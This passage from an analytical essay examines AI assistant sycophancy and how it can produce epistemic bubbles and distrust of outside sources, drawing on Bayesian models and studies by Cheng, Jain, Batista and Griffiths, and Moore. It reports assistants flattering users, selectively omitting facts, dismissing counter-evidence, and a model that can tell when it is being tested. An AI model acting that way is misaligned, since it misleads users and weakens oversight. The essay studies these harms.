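where the sums run over all possible items. The two *p*(*d*) terms cancel, and the remaining probabilities of the items add up to 1. The true state of the world doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation, so the conversation cannot bring a group of users closer to it on average.

Yet every item of evidence shifts each individual's belief, and a belief that keeps moving while its expected value stays the same will eventually settle near 0% or 100%. If 100 tenants each start at 70%, about 70 will end up sure that the water is to blame and about 30 sure that it isn't, whatever the truth. If the evidence came from the world instead, nearly all 100 would end up with the right answer. A tenant who knew that the evidence depended only on what they had told the assistant would ignore it. As in the model of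 Chandra and colleagues, the harm depends on the user mistaking the assistant for an impartial source.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. The researchers gave the model different instructions for each of five groups.

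| What the researchers told the assistant to do | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show even-number sequences from a random list, whatever the participant guessed | 29.5% |
| Show sequences that fit the true rule but break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise and validate the participant, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% |
| Show sequences that fit both the true rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% |
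| Run the task, with no further instructions (the default) | 5.9% |

Discovery rates differed significantly across the five groups overall, and between random sequences and the default model. Batista and Griffiths had predicted a gap between confirming and disconfirming sequences, but it was not significant. The default group did significantly worse than the disconfirming group, but only barely, and in a one-sided test. It did not differ significantly from the confirming group. The researchers describe the default and confirming groups as statistically equivalent, but they allowed a margin of 11.9 percentage points. That margin is too wide to mean much when the rates are this low, since the disconfirming group's 14.1% was also within 11.9 points of the default group's rate.

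The results for confidence were clearer. From the first round to the third, confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and by 5.4 with the default model, but these two increases did not differ significantly. Confidence fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 with random ones. The confirming and default groups each differed significantly from the disconfirming group. Among people who never found the rule, confidence still rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences but fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. The random sequences therefore helped even many of the people who did not find the rule, because they at least learned that their guess was wrong.

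This closely matches the factual sycophant, since the confirming sequences all obeyed the true rule and misled people only by omission. The group with the flattering assistant found the rule at least as often as the default group, which suggests that the choice of examples, more than the praise, kept people from finding it.

Random sequences did much better than those chosen to disprove each guess, which is surprising. Perhaps a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still suggests that the numbers must go up by equal steps. Dropouts may also explain some of the gap. Of those who saw random sequences, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones, and the people who left may have been the most confused. Still, counting a loss of that size as failures would lower the 29.5% success rate only to about 25%.

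The experiment had no group that worked without an assistant, so it cannot show that the default model made people worse at finding the rule than they would have been alone. It was also short, with a median time of 5.4 minutes, and participants had no stake in the answer. More importantly, they couldn't propose their own sequences and learn whether they fitted the rule, as people could in Wason's original puzzle. Every example came from the assistant, as in the formal models.

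### Adding other sources

The tenant has other sources, including a sister, a doctor and a switch on the softener. Outside evidence would clearly help, but having some is not always enough. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's practice of publicising genuine research that happened to suit it. In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear directly from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist, who sees everyone's results and passes on only those that favour the old treatment.

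Every result is real, and the policy makers update on all of them by Bayes' rule. Yet under many settings the scientists settle on the truth while the policy makers become almost certain of the falsehood. The effect weakens as each policy maker listens to more scientists. The policy makers mistakenly treat the propagandist's results as a fair sample, and they sometimes count a result twice because they also heard it from the scientist who produced it. A deferential assistant should usually be less of a threat than this propagandist, because it pushes only in the direction the user already leans.

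The model of Chandra and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much outside contact the tenant would need. If a naive tenant is already convinced of the water theory and the assistant is factual but always sycophantic, 64 of every 100 replies will support the theory and 36 will count against it, a surplus of 28 for the falsehood. Of every 100 items from impartial outside sources, 60 will support the truth and 40 the falsehood, a surplus of 20 for the truth. So the tenant would need more than 140 outside items for every 100 replies before their belief tended back towards the truth. If the assistant is sycophantic only half the time, 20 outside items would offset its influence. But if it is always sycophantic and has ten facts to choose from each round, the tenant would need almost 500.

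Even after the tenant stops using the assistant, recovery may be slow. Someone who has reached 99% has a surplus of 12 misleading items, and it would take about 60 impartial items of the same strength, on average, to offset them. Stronger evidence would work faster: if a doctor is four times as likely to dismiss the theory when it is false as when it is true, four independent dismissals would bring the tenant's belief below 50%. Learning how the assistant picks its facts might work faster still, because the tenant could then discount all of its past replies at once.

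Outside contact also helps less if the other people have been talking to similar assistants. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, object that earlier models leave out everyone except the user and the chatbot. They simulate a network of people who each have an assistant and are also drawn towards their neighbours' beliefs. Without intervention, the network can stay stuck in a false belief because most people's neighbours share it. A few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth and pass it on can correct the others' beliefs. The model borrows its equations from physics and doesn't assume that users update rationally. Its users have two stable states of belief, one of them delusional, and conform to their neighbours whether or not those neighbours have good evidence.

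*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) also gives the user two stable states but lets the assistant retrieve evidence from the internet. The outcome depends on the assistant's sycophancy, the user's taste for flattery, and how genuine the sources are. An assistant that searches the web for the tenant is therefore not necessarily an independent check, since it may still choose which results the tenant sees.

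### What this implies for bubbles and echo chambers

These calculations assume the tenant gives an outside item the same weight as one from the assistant. In an echo chamber, the tenant would have learned to discount doctors, so no amount of contact with them would help.

The models of Chandra and colleagues and of Batista and Griffiths cannot produce that distrust of outsiders, because neither includes any outsiders and the assistant offers evidence only about the question itself. The naive user trusts the assistant fully from the start and never reconsiders. The informed user does reconsider, and trusts a blatant flatterer less as the conversation goes on, whereas in an echo chamber trust grows. Both models therefore describe an epistemic bubble in which the assistant both omits evidence and supplies the bootstrapped corroboration. They show that agreement and omission are enough to make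 a careful reasoner certain of a falsehood, provided that the person mistakes the assistant for an impartial source and hears too little from anyone else.

Real assistants sometimes go further than the simulated ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence when confronted with it. False certainty might also lead users to distrust other sources, even if the assistant does nothing to encourage it. A tenant who is 99% sure that the water is to blame may find it easier to believe that the doctor is careless than that the theory is wrong. Only a model in which users also learn which sources to trust can represent this effect.

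## How often assistants defer and what that does to users' certainty

In these simulations, the danger to the user depended heavily on how often the assistant was sycophantic. That rate is hard to estimate for real assistants because it varies by subject and product, and companies keep replacing their models. Chandra and colleagues cited rates of 50% to 70%, which came from tests of older models.

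### Giving way on facts

The simplest test of whether a model defers is to ask a factual question, wait for the correct answer, reply "Are you sure?" and see whether the model changes its mind. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that models often did. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that SycEval later found models agreed more often when users stated their view at the start than when they challenged an answer afterward. The paper also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that models agreed more with a belief the user held than with one attributed to somebody else. The tenant opens every conversation with their own belief, "I think it's the water", so the model was especially likely to agree.

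Newer models defer less on facts but more in what they praise. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each finding. They called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. But the tendency to give praise that follows the user's own preference had grown stronger than in the original research, one of only three findings of the 50 to do so, which makes an assistant's praise a worse guide to quality than before.

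Deference varies between models, so a finding about it can be outdated for some and still hold for others. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which researchers repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. Across seven models, the share of replies that affirmed the falsehood ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. If someone made such a claim once a night for two weeks, and each reply were independent of the others, they would have an 84% chance of at least one endorsement from the model that affirmed it most often and a 1% chance from the model that did so least. Even the first model would decline to endorse the claim about twelve times, so the main danger is to people who stop asking once they get the answer they want.

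*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that the way models maintained a position when challenged differed from vendor to vendor across 44 models. Which product someone uses may therefore matter a good deal. But the researchers measured each behaviour with a single wording, and found that changing one word could shift a result considerably. They also ran these tests with the models' reasoning switched off, so the same products might behave differently in ordinary use.

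Anthropic also reports progress. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the tests the new model went through, it says sycophancy has "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. Replies with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone became slightly more common. A large shift in that direction would be a poor substitute for sycophancy, because an assistant that discourages every theory gives the tenant no more information than one that welcomes every theory.

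The same card gives a reason to be careful with all these tests. Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish an evaluation from real use, and the model said more often than earlier ones that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw only modest effects on its behaviour, but a model that recognises a sycophancy test could be firmer there than with a real user. Results also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. It also found substantial levels of harmful behaviour in updated models.

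### Taking the user's side in personal matters

Asking "Are you sure?" is a useful test only when the assistant has a correct answer it could abandon. But people also ask assistants whether they were right to skip a wedding or read a partner's messages. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. An assistant can do this even while contradicting what the user says. For example, someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may hope the assistant will disagree.

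Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of messages to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They then used another model to judge whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done.

| What the user described | Number of messages | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal problem, with a request for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 86% |
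| A conflict in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| A potentially harmful action, such as deceiving someone | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

*Science* published a later version of the study in March 2026, with a gap of 49 instead of 47 in the first row. News reports often presented this as a ratio, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) did for Fortune in *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*. The blogger Jason Lee (2026) argues in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?") that the figure has to mean percentage points, because the most agreeable model approved 94% of the time, which the reports put at 55 points above the human average. On that reading, the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

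These percentages exclude replies that took no explicit side. On the requests for advice, the median model's rate came from only 885 replies, so it doesn't mean that assistants explicitly approve of 86% of what people tell them. A reply can also approve implicitly, as when a user writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the assistant accepts X by answering with a list of suggestions. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they also counted implicit approval.

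The Reddit posts suggest that a lack of information can't fully explain why assistants side with users. Osler argued that some agreement is unavoidable because an assistant can't check a user's account of a private quarrel. But the Reddit users who judged these writers had also read only the writer's side, and they still found fault. Models cleared the writer in about half of the same cases. The human verdicts are an imperfect standard, since they probably reflect American norms and Reddit commenters may be harsher than a sensible friend.

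Anthropic's figures from real conversations look less alarming. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

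Both subjects are close to Nguyen's cognitive islands, so the assistant was most sycophantic where users were least likely to notice. The figures fit two explanations. Training may correct errors most easily where someone can mark an answer wrong, or users may have stronger feelings about these subjects and push harder.

Anthropic's figures can't simply replace the 50% to 70% in the model of Chandra and colleagues. Anthropic counts a conversation as sycophantic if its classifier detects sycophantic behaviour in it, whereas the model uses the share of replies in which the assistant picks its facts to suit the user. An assistant could be frank in tone and hold its position but still pick facts this way, for example by mentioning sodium and leaving out coffee.

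### What the assistant remembers about the user

Someone who suspects an assistant of flattery can start a new conversation and ask a neutral question, but this precaution fails if the assistant has stored information about them. Many chatbots now summarize past conversations in a profile and use it in later ones. A line such as "believes softened water disturbs their sleep" could affect the answer to a question that doesn't mention water.

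Jain and colleagues tested how such background affects sycophancy. They recruited 38 students from 11 American colleges, who for two weeks took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics including coursework, health, money and travel. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

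The models answered each question under three conditions: with no background, after a student's two weeks of conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The last two columns of the table give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with the conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
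| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini was the least sycophantic of the five assistants when it had no background on the user, but with a memory profile it cleared the user of blame in roughly three cases out of four. Its score in a blank conversation was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved once it had a profile.

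The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction did more to make the models flatter people than the information about the user did. Other results also count against the information as the cause. Three of the models became more agreeable after long stretches of machine-written conversation that had nothing to do with the student, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Students rated how well two of the models described their personalities, and those models were not significantly more agreeable when the description was better. The results for GPT-5.1 suggest that a model can have a good deal of information about its user without becoming more agreeable. If the instruction is the cause, a company could change it without removing the memory.

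In a second test, Jain and colleagues examined how models present information. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including immigration and taxes. The request contained no opinion. Each student then compared two explanations, one written with their conversations as background and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their own politics.

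Background alone made no significant difference, but when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved towards those views. When students rated the model's description of their politics very accurate, the shift was between a quarter and half a point compared with cases where the model made no guess. GPT-4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%, although few of the conversations were about politics.

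This second result may matter more than the first for an epistemic bubble. The students had not asked for agreement and would normally have seen only one of the two explanations. Such hidden tailoring can continue as a user moves from one subject to the next.

The formal models could also predict greater danger if the assistant had memory. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, a factual sycophant was much less dangerous to naive users who switched between the two views than to those who always voiced the false one. But an assistant that remembers the tenant's theory can respond to it even when the tenant has doubts and asks an open question. The tenant would then no longer get different evidence by changing their mind.

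Jain and colleagues studied only a few dozen students, and companies have since released newer models. They couldn't access the memory profiles inside commercial products, so they built their own, and the commercial ones may work better or worse. They also dropped some of Llama's conversations because it produced gibberish. Most importantly, they measured what the models wrote, not what the students came to believe. In MIT EECS's news article about the work, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, one of the researchers warns users that a model's behaviour can change as they keep talking to it. A user who tested an assistant in the first week and found it frank would have little reason to test it again.

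### What agreement does to people

An assistant can agree with users without changing their minds, so its effect on them needs separate experiments. Steve Rathje and colleagues state their result in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people rate such assistants in everyday tasks, cites the paper. Extremity and overconfidence are separate changes. The tenant's attitude becomes more extreme if they go from thinking the water contributes a little to thinking it explains everything. They become overconfident if they hold either view more firmly than the evidence justifies. The two changes often occur together, but only the increase in extremity is belief polarization in the usual sense.

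Cheng and colleagues studied people's certainty about personal conflicts in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users, and answered questions as if they were the writer.

The second experiment was closer to ordinary use. Another 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The researchers made two versions of the model, one sycophantic and one not, and checked that the sycophantic one approved of users' actions about as often as commercial products do. Both experiments used seven-point scales. The table compares people who got the sycophantic version with those who got the other version.

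| Outcome | Imagined conflict | The person's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The effects were much smaller for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they remembered details that no reply could change. Calculated back from the percentages, the average rating for being in the right was about 5.2 out of 7 among people who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic model, and about 4.2 among the others. The first group's willingness to make repairs averaged about 4.4, still slightly above the middle of the scale, so one flattering conversation didn't turn most of them against making up.

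The *Science* version has three experiments and 2,405 participants. According to Lee, the share of people in it who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50% on an exploratory measure. That is more worrying than a half-point difference on a scale of intentions, but researchers should treat it as a lead to follow up because the experiments were not designed to test it.

Cheng and colleagues offer a possible explanation. The sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person in the conflict significantly less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. If this made the difference, people became more certain partly because the assistant left out the other person's side, as one would expect in an epistemic bubble. That would also fit the rule-discovery experiment, in which the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. And it may explain why *AI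 Sycophancy and Decisions* found that people's choices converged despite the flattery, since the ordinary model in that study still gave considerations on both sides. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't vary how much the model said about the other person while keeping its approval constant, so they can't separate the effects of the omission and the approval.

A human-like manner seems to matter less than Au Yeung and colleagues supposed. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies to the imagined conflicts in a warm, human style and others in a machine-like one, and sycophancy had its effect either way. Knowing that a reply came from an AI did not protect people either, according to The Decoder's report on the *Science* version. The effects also changed very little when the researchers accounted for age, personality and attitudes to AI.

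### Why people go back to an agreeable assistant

Participants in both experiments trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a slight preference for agreement overall, but a strong one on Chatbot Arena when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Those claims are closer to the conflicts in these experiments.

The extra trust may come from enjoyment, but a careful reasoner might also show it, as the calculation about the spouse's hurtful remark demonstrated. A rating taken after one conversation isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and participants couldn't hear what the same model would have told the other person.

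Jain and colleagues mention an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement increased trust when the model was otherwise less friendly. Perhaps people suspect a friendly assistant of trying to please them, but believe a less friendly one is giving its honest judgement when it agrees. If so, a company that made its assistant sound more neutral without making it less agreeable could make the problem worse.

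In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the most important result for the echo chamber view is that one conversation raised users' trust in the assistant, which is one side of Nguyen's trust gap. But people who trust the assistant a little more may also put a little more trust in a friend who agrees with them.

### What one conversation can and cannot show

Random assignment allows Cheng and colleagues to conclude that the version of the model caused the difference in certainty, but not how much each version contributed. A gap of one point could mean that the flattering model raised people's confidence by a point, that the more critical model lowered it by a point, or a mixture of the two. This matters for the question of echo chambers because, if the critical model caused the whole gap, the flattering model would have left people's certainty unchanged, and the harm would be that it fails to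 correct them.

It is also unclear who was mistaken. The imagined quarrels at least came with a verdict from Reddit, but nobody had judged the conflicts that people brought from their own lives, and the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones in which beliefs could change. Some of these participants must have been right. For them, more certainty was an improvement, and apologizing might have been a mistake. The rule-discovery experiment avoided this problem because its puzzle had a correct answer.

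Belief polarization needs at least two people, or one person at two different times. If both spouses take the same quarrel to the same assistant, each from their own side, and each comes away a point surer of being right, the distance between them grows by two points without either hearing from the other. Cheng and colleagues' findings make this seem likely, but they questioned only one party to each conflict. Rathje and colleagues' finding that attitudes become more extreme is closer to direct evidence, because people who start on opposite sides and both become more extreme must end up further apart.

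It is unclear whether the added certainty lasts. The debunking experiments showed that the effect of one short conversation can last two months, but a conspiracy theorist who gives up a theory may not hear about it again for weeks, whereas a spouse is there to give a different account the next morning. Fewer people will challenge the tenant if nobody else in the building cares about the water.

It would be just as risky to multiply the effect of one session by the number of sessions in a year. In the eight-week experiment with the secretly persuasive chatbot, universal basic income seldom came up and attitudes toward it hardly moved. Quarrels and worries about sleep probably come up more often, but each session starts from a higher level of certainty, which leaves less room on the scale for a further increase. Real conversations are also often shorter than those in the laboratory. In WildChat,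 a large collection of chatbot conversations that Jain and colleagues cite, the average is 2.5 turns, compared with eight rounds in the experiment on people's own conflicts.

Effects could also build up through what users ask next. In 2024, a group led by a different Sharma from the one who examined preference models studied people looking for political information. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, people searched more selectively when they used language models, and the researchers called the result a "generative echo chamber". By Nguyen's definitions it is closer to a bubble, since selective questions leave voices out without discrediting them. This can happen even if the assistant isn't sycophantic. A tenant who asks only about sodium will get accurate answers, and each answer will lead to another question about sodium.

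## Whether users come to distrust outside sources

A tenant who asks only about sodium may become certain of the water theory, but they are at most in an epistemic bubble as long as they would still listen to a doctor. An echo chamber also requires a wide trust gap, which an assistant could create by criticizing doctors, friends and other outside sources. But the tenant may also lose trust in a doctor simply because the doctor disagrees, and an assistant can make that loss much larger without ever having mentioned doctors.

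### How disagreement lowers trust

Suppose the tenant is 80% sure of the water theory and has no experience of either the assistant or the doctor. The tenant thinks each is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right half the time. A good judge would agree with the tenant 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a useless one would agree half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a source is a good judge rises from 50% to about 60% if it agrees once, or 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), and falls to about 34% if it disagrees once, or 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5).

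The tenant has used their own belief to judge who is reliable. People often do this, and often rightly. Someone who hears a stranger say that the Earth is flat learns more about the stranger than about the Earth. But the tenant would reason the same way whether or not the water theory was true. If it is false, the tenant trusts the doctor less for correctly rejecting it.

The assistant matters because it raises the tenant's confidence before the doctor speaks. The table shows what happens if the assistant has agreed several times and the tenant treats each reply as an independent judgement. "Trust" is how likely the tenant thinks it is that a source is a good judge.

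| Times the assistant has agreed | Belief before the doctor's dismissal | Belief after it | Trust in the assistant after it | Trust in the doctor after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 63% | 50% | 34% |
| One | 90% | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Five | 99% | 97% | 92% | 18% |

In the first row, the tenant's prior belief alone creates a trust gap of 16 points. After five agreements the gap is 74 points, and the doctor's opinion hardly changes the tenant's mind.

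The philosophers Leah Henderson and Alexander Gebharter study a simpler version of this model in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (2021). A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one supports the hypothesis with a fixed probability *a*, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If a person gives the hypothesis a probability of *h*, a report in its favour multiplies their odds that the source is reliable by *h*/*a*, and a report against it multiplies them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *a*). So when *h* is greater than *a*, the person comes to trust a supportive source more and a critical one less. For example, if *h* is 80%, *a* is 50%, and the person starts out thinking the source is 50% likely to be reliable, that figure rises to 62% after a supportive report or falls to 29% after a critical one.

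In this model, a single report can move two people's trust in its source in opposite directions, but not their beliefs about the hypothesis. Two conflicting reports can move their beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose Alice is initially 75% sure of a hypothesis and Bob 25% sure. One source supports it and another opposes it. Alice gives the supporting source a 60% chance of being reliable and the opposing one 40%, while Bob does the reverse. With *a* at 0.4, Alice's belief rises to 87% and Bob's falls to 20%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their beliefs move apart because they trusted different sources from the start. If both had trusted the two sources equally, their beliefs would have moved in the same direction, however far apart they began.

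Alice's trust happens to favour the source that supports her existing belief. If she and Bob swapped starting beliefs but kept their trust as it was, the same two reports would bring them closer together, to 43% and 70%. Henderson and Gebharter point out that nothing in the model ties trust to belief, so polarisation depends on which beliefs happen to be paired with which levels of trust. A deferential assistant, however, supports whatever its user already thinks, so a user who has come to trust it most will always find that their most trusted source agrees with them.

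The model also has limits as an account of real disputes. In the classic experiment on belief polarization, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Henderson and Gebharter doubt that their model explains the result, because participants had no reason beforehand to trust one study more than the other. They think it fits everyday life better, where people usually know something about a source before hearing from it. Someone who has used an assistant for months has this kind of prior knowledge about it.

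### Whether the gap can close again

Distrust of this kind is easier to undo than the distrust that a cult teaches. Suppose the tenant has heard the assistant agree five times and then sees several doctors, each with an even chance of being a good judge. If six doctors independently dismissed the tenant's belief, the tenant's confidence in it would fall to 33%. The tenant would then give each doctor a 49% chance of being a good judge, close to the original 50%, and the assistant only 31%. The tenant would now trust the doctors more than the assistant, because the simplest explanation would be that the doctors were right and the assistant was wrong. Without the assistant, two dismissals would have been enough to bring the tenant's confidence below 50%.

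In Nguyen's echo chambers, by contrast, members have a reason to dismiss the sixth doctor as readily as the first. The tenant could acquire such a reason by deciding that all doctors repeat the same script. People are also unlikely to see six doctors about a water softener. A tenant who gives the first doctor an 18% chance of being a good judge may not look for a second, and so may never hear what other doctors think.

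A tenant who knows that assistants flatter people is better protected, but only partly. If they start out thinking it equally likely that the assistant is a good judge, is useless or always agrees, five agreements would lower their estimate that it is a good judge only from 33% to 31%. But they would still judge doctors by the water theory. Because they were fairly sure of the theory to begin with, a doctor's dismissal of it would lower their trust in the doctor from 50% to 30%.

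*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows that judging sources against one's own reasoning can do great damage even when one's own bias is tiny. People in the model follow a long series of news stories and never learn the truth about any of them, so they decide whom to trust by comparing each outlet's reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased.

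The damage is greatest when that reasoning is poor. Suppose a person's conclusions have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. Even a perfect outlet's reports would then have a correlation of only 0.1 with those conclusions, and a worthless outlet's would normally have none. Now suppose the person shares a slight political bias with one worthless outlet, and this produces a correlation of 0.05. That outlet will seem half as accurate as a perfect one, and more accurate than an honest outlet whose reports have a correlation of 0.4 with the truth.

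According to Gentzkow and colleagues, such gaps in trust can be about as large among people who see every outlet as among people who choose only one. If so, exposure to outside sources may not change people's minds even when nobody has discredited those sources. This weakens an otherwise good test for telling bubbles from echo chambers. A person who hears the other side and doesn't change their mind may have learned their distrust from a cult leader or an assistant, or may have reached it alone by reasoning from a mistaken starting point.

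Unlike the outlets in this model, a deferential assistant tailors what it says to each user, so it matches the user's random mistakes as well as any political bias. A user who thinks their own judgement is excellent won't find so much agreement odd.

It is debatable whether this gap in trust amounts to an echo chamber. On Nguyen's definition, discrediting and boosting have to create the gap, and here the user's own reasoning creates most of it. The user also distrusts only people who have disagreed, whereas cult members distrust outsiders they have never met. But the effect on the tenant, who has heard agreement five times, is much the same as an echo chamber's, at least until more doctors give their views.

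### Whether people judge sources this way

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their trust in a source after hearing what it says. In one experiment, 131 people read short descriptions of speakers, such as Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, and rated their reliability from 0 to 10. They then read a claim by the same speaker and rated the speaker again. Some read an expected claim, such as that drinking plenty helps a severe cough. Others read an unexpected one, such as that valium is one of the best remedies.

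An expected claim raised the speaker's rated reliability by 0.45 points, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people from an online labour market, expected claims again raised the rating, by 0.51 points, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2, too little to distinguish from no change. The evidence that agreement raises trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that disagreement lowers it. The pattern in the second experiment would still lead a user to trust the assistant more than the doctor, but the gap would be smaller and would come more from increased trust in the assistant than from reduced trust in the doctor.

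The experiments tested claims that most people would find plausible or odd, not claims that contradicted a belief the participant cared about. A tenant who has argued with the landlord for months might judge a doctor more harshly for disagreeing with them, or might make allowances if they have known the doctor for years.

Collins and colleagues ran two companion experiments on how a speaker's reliability affects belief in what they say. A reliable speaker made a claim more convincing by about two points out of ten. An unreliable speaker, such as Michael the drug addict, made it less convincing than it had been with no speaker, by 0.72 points in one experiment and 1.73 in the other. People apparently treated an unreliable speaker's support for a claim as evidence that it was false.

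The models above leave this effect out. Their least reliable source is no better than a coin toss, which a sensible person ignores, so a doctor's dismissal can never strengthen the tenant's belief. If the tenant came to see the doctor as these participants saw an unreliable speaker, a dismissal would strengthen it, as Welch's surrender strengthened the beliefs of the Pizzagate forum. But the researchers told participants from the start what sort of person was speaking. A single odd claim lowered a speaker's rating by about one point at most, and it would probably take something worse than one disagreement to make a patient treat a family doctor's word as evidence for the opposite.

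Trust can also spread from one subject to another. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found that people thought those who shared their politics were better at tasks unrelated to politics, and turned to them for help with those tasks even when others were more accurate. If something similar happens with assistants, a tenant whose assistant sides with them against their landlord could come to trust it more about sleep as well, which would give it an advantage over a doctor who has never discussed the landlord. However, the participants were judging other people, and they might be more careful with a machine.

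### Discrediting in the records of harmful cases

Researchers have to read real conversations to find out whether assistants turn users against other people as well as agreeing with them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (March 2026), Jared Moore and colleagues examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply them to every message.

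More than 80% of the chatbots' messages in the conversations showed markers of sycophancy, though a figure caption in the same paper gives more than 70%. The chatbots praised or encouraged the user in about 65% of their messages and gave the user or their ideas grand significance in 37.5%. The total also includes neutral-sounding summaries of what the user had just said, which a frank assistant might write too. In a check of 560 messages, human readers confirmed only 61% of Gemini's labels. The check included many messages that Gemini had picked out, but the exact rates still deserve some caution.

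None of the 28 codes records whether a chatbot disparaged other people or urged the user to avoid them, which is the main requirement of Nguyen's definition. The table shows the four closest codes, with rates averaged across the 19 users.

| Code | Share of the messages it could apply to | Result of a check on 20 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims a connection with the user that others lack | 7.7% of chatbot messages | Humans confirmed 7 of 11 labels |
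| Chatbot claims that others admire the user, or will | 3.6% of chatbot messages | Humans confirmed neither of 2 labels |
| Chatbot explains away counterevidence | 2.7% of chatbot messages | No example among the 20 messages |
| User feels alone or misunderstood | 1.6% of user messages | Humans confirmed 9 of 10 labels |

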